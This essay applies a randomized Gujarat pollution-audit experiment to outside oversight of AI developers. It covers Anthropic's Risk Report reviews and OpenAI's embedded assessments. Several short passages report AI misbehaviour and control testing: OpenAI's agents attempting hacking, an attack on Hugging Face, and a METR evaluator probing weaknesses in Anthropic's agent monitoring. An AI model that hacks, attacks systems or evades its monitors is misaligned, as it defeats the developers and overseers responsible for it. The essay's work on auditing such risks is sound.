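In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for highly polluting factories. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The factories in this study used private firms, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. Under the written rules, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm for inaccurate reports.

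The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. The low price suggests that auditors often skipped measurements.

The study covered 473 factories in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

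- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool of money raised for the study.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings. A back-check is a second, independent measurement of a case that someone has already reported on.
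- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked some factories under the old system without warning the auditors. Auditors there had falsely reported a reading below the legal limit in 29% of audits. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, much as Colombian officials' estimates bunched just under the cutoffs for stricter purchasing rules. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report compliance falsely, a fall of about 80%.

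Some of the false readings under the old system may have been honest, because auditors arranged their visits in advance. A factory could run its pollution controls on the day and switch them off before an unannounced back-check. But factories under both systems knew when the auditors were coming, so advance notice cannot explain why readings were more accurate under the new system. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from the new system attracting more honest firms.

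Factories in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest factories improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. The new system did not significantly change the share of factories that ignored the requirement and submitted no audit, which was about 30% in a given year.

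The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A factory could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings, and back-checks would be less effective if lenient auditors still won more business. Comparisons over time suggest that the accuracy bonuses helped further, but the researchers did not assign the bonuses at random.

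### When honest reporting pays

Let G be the assessor's gain from understating harm, q the chance of a back-check, and P the penalty if the back-check exposes the false report. Understating brings an average return of

G − q × P

Honesty is more profitable when this is negative, that is, when q × P exceeds G. With a 20% chance of a back-check, the penalty must be more than five times the gain.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that collecting and analysing the samples, including travel, cost about 26,000 rupees per audit. An auditor who invented the readings would have saved that amount. To deter this, the penalty had to exceed 26,000 ÷ 0.2, or 130,000 rupees, which is nearly three times the fee for an audit.

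The bonuses were too small to provide this penalty. On average figures, an auditor who invented every reading would have saved 26,000 rupees per audit and lost at most 17,500 by falling from the highest pay level to the lowest. Many auditors probably also feared losing their certificates or future assignments, or preferred to do the job properly once the fee covered it.

The other changes reduced G. Under the old system, a lenient auditor could expect the factory to hire it again and recommend it to others. Random assignment removed that reward, and fixed pay meant the fee did not depend on pleasing the factory.

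The condition can be impossible to meet if the law caps penalties. Suppose an accurate risk estimate would delay an AI model's release and cost the developer $50 million. With a 20% chance of a back-check, the penalty would have to exceed $250 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53 would be too small even if someone checked every estimate. However, P also includes losses other than fines, such as Cruise's loss of its permits.

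Back-checks also fail when nobody can measure the harm well. If a back-check exposes a false report with probability d, the condition becomes

q × d × P > G

In Gujarat, d was probably high because the engineers measured the same pollutants at the same points, typically ten days after the auditor. If d were only 5%, the penalty would have to be 100 times the gain, and no penalty would be large enough if d were zero.

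For some AI risks, d may be close to zero. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims about this risk that an auditor could cleanly verify. Punishing assessors whenever a second team disagreed with them would not solve the problem, because two honest teams could reach different conclusions, and each would have a reason to report whatever it expected the other to report.

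### Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's current policy requires outside review of a Risk Report in two situations. One is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, a power the trust gained in April 2026. The other is when Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits so much that outsiders could not judge its conclusions. If Anthropic wrongly puts its models below the threshold, the review that might have caught the mistake is optional unless the trust asks for it.

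Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but the trust must approve them. A reviewer cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its income should not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with it. Under the policy, reviewers receive nearly the whole report and are asked to comment publicly within 30 days. They cannot disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

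For the August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic worked with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. The first METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and its feedback led only to minor changes.

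Another METR team had much deeper access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

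This team examined whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress, which is roughly the threshold for automated AI research. In its public report, Anthropic had said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2. It thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's biology trial of Claude Opus 4.5 had also produced a figure of 1.97, against a limit of 2, but two such results could easily be a coincidence.

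METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, so METR did not find the statement false. But the statement left out most of the doubt, which matters a great deal when an estimate is so close to a threshold. Under a rule-out standard, that doubt would have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed.

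Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing in general terms. PyTorchKR's *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, adds that partway through the project Anthropic dropped an agreed check of how it allocated its computing power. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than they should.

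Anthropic announced broader access for evaluators before METR published either review. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, said that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". A Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), says the team has six people, with nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

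### OpenAI's embedded assessments

An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices. Evaluators have more often tested a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

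The first embedded assessments were small. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 trying to get past Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not query the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

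In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host embedded evaluators permanently. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outside evaluators employee-like access too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will look for attempts to subvert OpenAI's controls and ask whether the company would notice them.
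- METR will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions.
- Transluce will examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception and cheating.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training.

OpenAI chose the assessors, but it does not seem to have looked for lenient ones. Transluce had already exposed attempted hacking by OpenAI's agents without being asked, much as Airwars does with air strikes. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire refused.

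Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November, gives the fullest terms. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment and office space. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. The assessment lasts six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access that Transluce requests. Transluce will publish a list of those requests and say which OpenAI refused.

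Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious restriction because risks such as the Hugging Face attack arise before release. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, and Transluce can take disputes to the committee.

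Apollo's team of six will stay for four months. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours but also gives the company some control over evidence from the people most likely to know about a problem.

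Critics say these terms fall far short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale. She objected that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI had recently fired, said the company was quietly abandoning its promise. He may have a grievance, but Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

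OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027, though the two sides have not settled the details.

### What researchers recommend

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular audits of AI companies' safety and security. It grades audits on four levels, by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues considered this the best current practice in January. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out such an audit. Several of the researchers work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which could gain from more auditing but also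 know its practical problems well.

For embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees doing similar work, and to receive any further information they request unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing.

| | OpenAI's embedded assessments | Reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's staff | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | Standard terms to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors (Brundage and colleagues) |
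| Who pays | Transluce takes no payment | METR took no payment | Disclose financial ties and explore new ways to pay auditors (Brundage and colleagues) |
| Access | Selected models, records and staff | The private report, with much deeper access for one METR team | The same as comparable employees (Charnock and colleagues) |
| Who may publish | Assessors, after redactions and with limits on some results | Reviewers, after redactions | Evaluators, in detail and at least quarterly, with narrow redactions (Charnock and colleagues) |
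| Disputes | Transluce can go to executives, then the board committee | The policy names no arbiter, but reviewers can publish objections | The board or another oversight body, then government if that fails (Charnock and colleagues) |

Current arrangements follow these recommendations most closely on payment and least closely on selection. Access varies widely. METR's new arrangement with Anthropic may meet the access standard that Charnock and colleagues propose, but OpenAI's pilots do not.

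Neither paper goes as far as recommending random assignment. Brundage and colleagues instead propose a body to oversee the auditors, similar to the one that inspects the auditors of American public companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work, which would increase P in the honesty condition.

Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large AI developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with it. Under Gujarat's old system, factories also had to hire their own auditors. AI auditors may have more to lose from a damaged reputation than a small firm selling cheap pollution reports, but the risk of losing their certificates did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest.

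### The case for limits

Developers have good reasons not to show outsiders everything. Anthropic argues that some information could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. It told METR that it made its redactions to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. If such details made competitors' models more powerful, publishing them could increase the danger the review was meant to assess.

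Thieves may also target outside assessors. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key giving paid access to public models, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, and has since increased its spending on security.

Charnock and colleagues reply that on-site work can make deep access safer, because the evaluators use the developer's equipment and the most sensitive material never leaves the building. The developer can also vet evaluators, limit what they take away and temporarily bar them from joining a competitor. These measures protect better against theft than against publication, since a report can still reveal a trade secret.

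The best compromise so far on publication is to let the assessor describe what the company removed and say whether the removals affected the conclusions. Readers then know how much they have to take on trust, even if they cannot check the evidence. Under its policy, Anthropic goes further and asks reviewers whether the redactions in its own reports are reasonable. Giving an oversight board the complete version also helps, provided the board has the expertise to understand it and is willing to challenge the company.

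Developers may also want time to fix problems before an assessor's findings are published. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include this. The delay is sensible for a flaw that an attacker could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that the company's risk estimate was too low, because publishing that would not help an attacker.

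The shortage of qualified assessors is the strongest objection to copying Gujarat directly. In the experiment, 34 to 42 audit firms took standard measurements, and more firms applied than were needed. Few organisations can investigate the training of an advanced AI model, and they specialise in different things. Assigning Goodfire at random to a biological weapons assessment, for example, would make little sense. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia to combine their skills, and that an accreditation scheme could help the field grow.

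Assessments also take up employees' time. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a dedicated company contact to reduce this. More access would not help much if assessors had too few staff to use it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

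### Which parts of the Gujarat reform AI oversight has

| Feature of the Gujarat reform | Position for AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | Missing: developers choose their assessors |
| Fixed pay from a central pool | Partly present: METR at Anthropic and Transluce at OpenAI take no payment, but there is no common pool |
| Random, unannounced back-checks | Missing: no second team routinely repeats a sample of assessors' work |
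| Bonuses for accuracy | Missing |

An assessor that refuses payment has one less reason to please the developer, but it still depends on the developer for access. OpenAI or Anthropic can decline to invite an assessor back, whereas a factory in Gujarat could not reject its assigned auditor. For a small research organisation, losing access to the most advanced models could matter as much as losing a fee. METR published an awkward finding about Anthropic, which is encouraging, but one case cannot show how assessors will behave when a finding would stop a profitable release.

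METR's review was partly a back-check on Anthropic, since it compared the company's public statement with the private figures. Nobody has back-checked METR. A second team could examine the same data, but an estimate of 1.5 would not show that METR's central estimate of about 2 was careless or dishonest, because METR considers any acceleration from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate plausible.

The Gujarat system also had a regulator that punished factories for high readings, which is probably why more accurate audits led to less pollution. An AI assessor's report goes mainly to the public and to the company's own leaders, who can decide to do nothing. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers publish a plan for responding to each report and that the most serious unresolved concerns eventually go to government.

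No trial has yet tested any of the Gujarat changes on AI developers. There are too few leading developers to randomise whole companies, but researchers could randomise individual safety claims, such as that a monitor catches a stated share of dangerous actions. The developer would choose the assessor for half the claims, and an independent body would assign one for the rest. A second team would then check every claim without warning.

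If false assurances fell from 29% to 6%, as false reports of compliance did in Gujarat, a trial with about 40 claims in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more claims if those from the same company tended to be wrong together. It would also have to start with claims that a second team could measure reliably, which would exclude many of the most serious risks.
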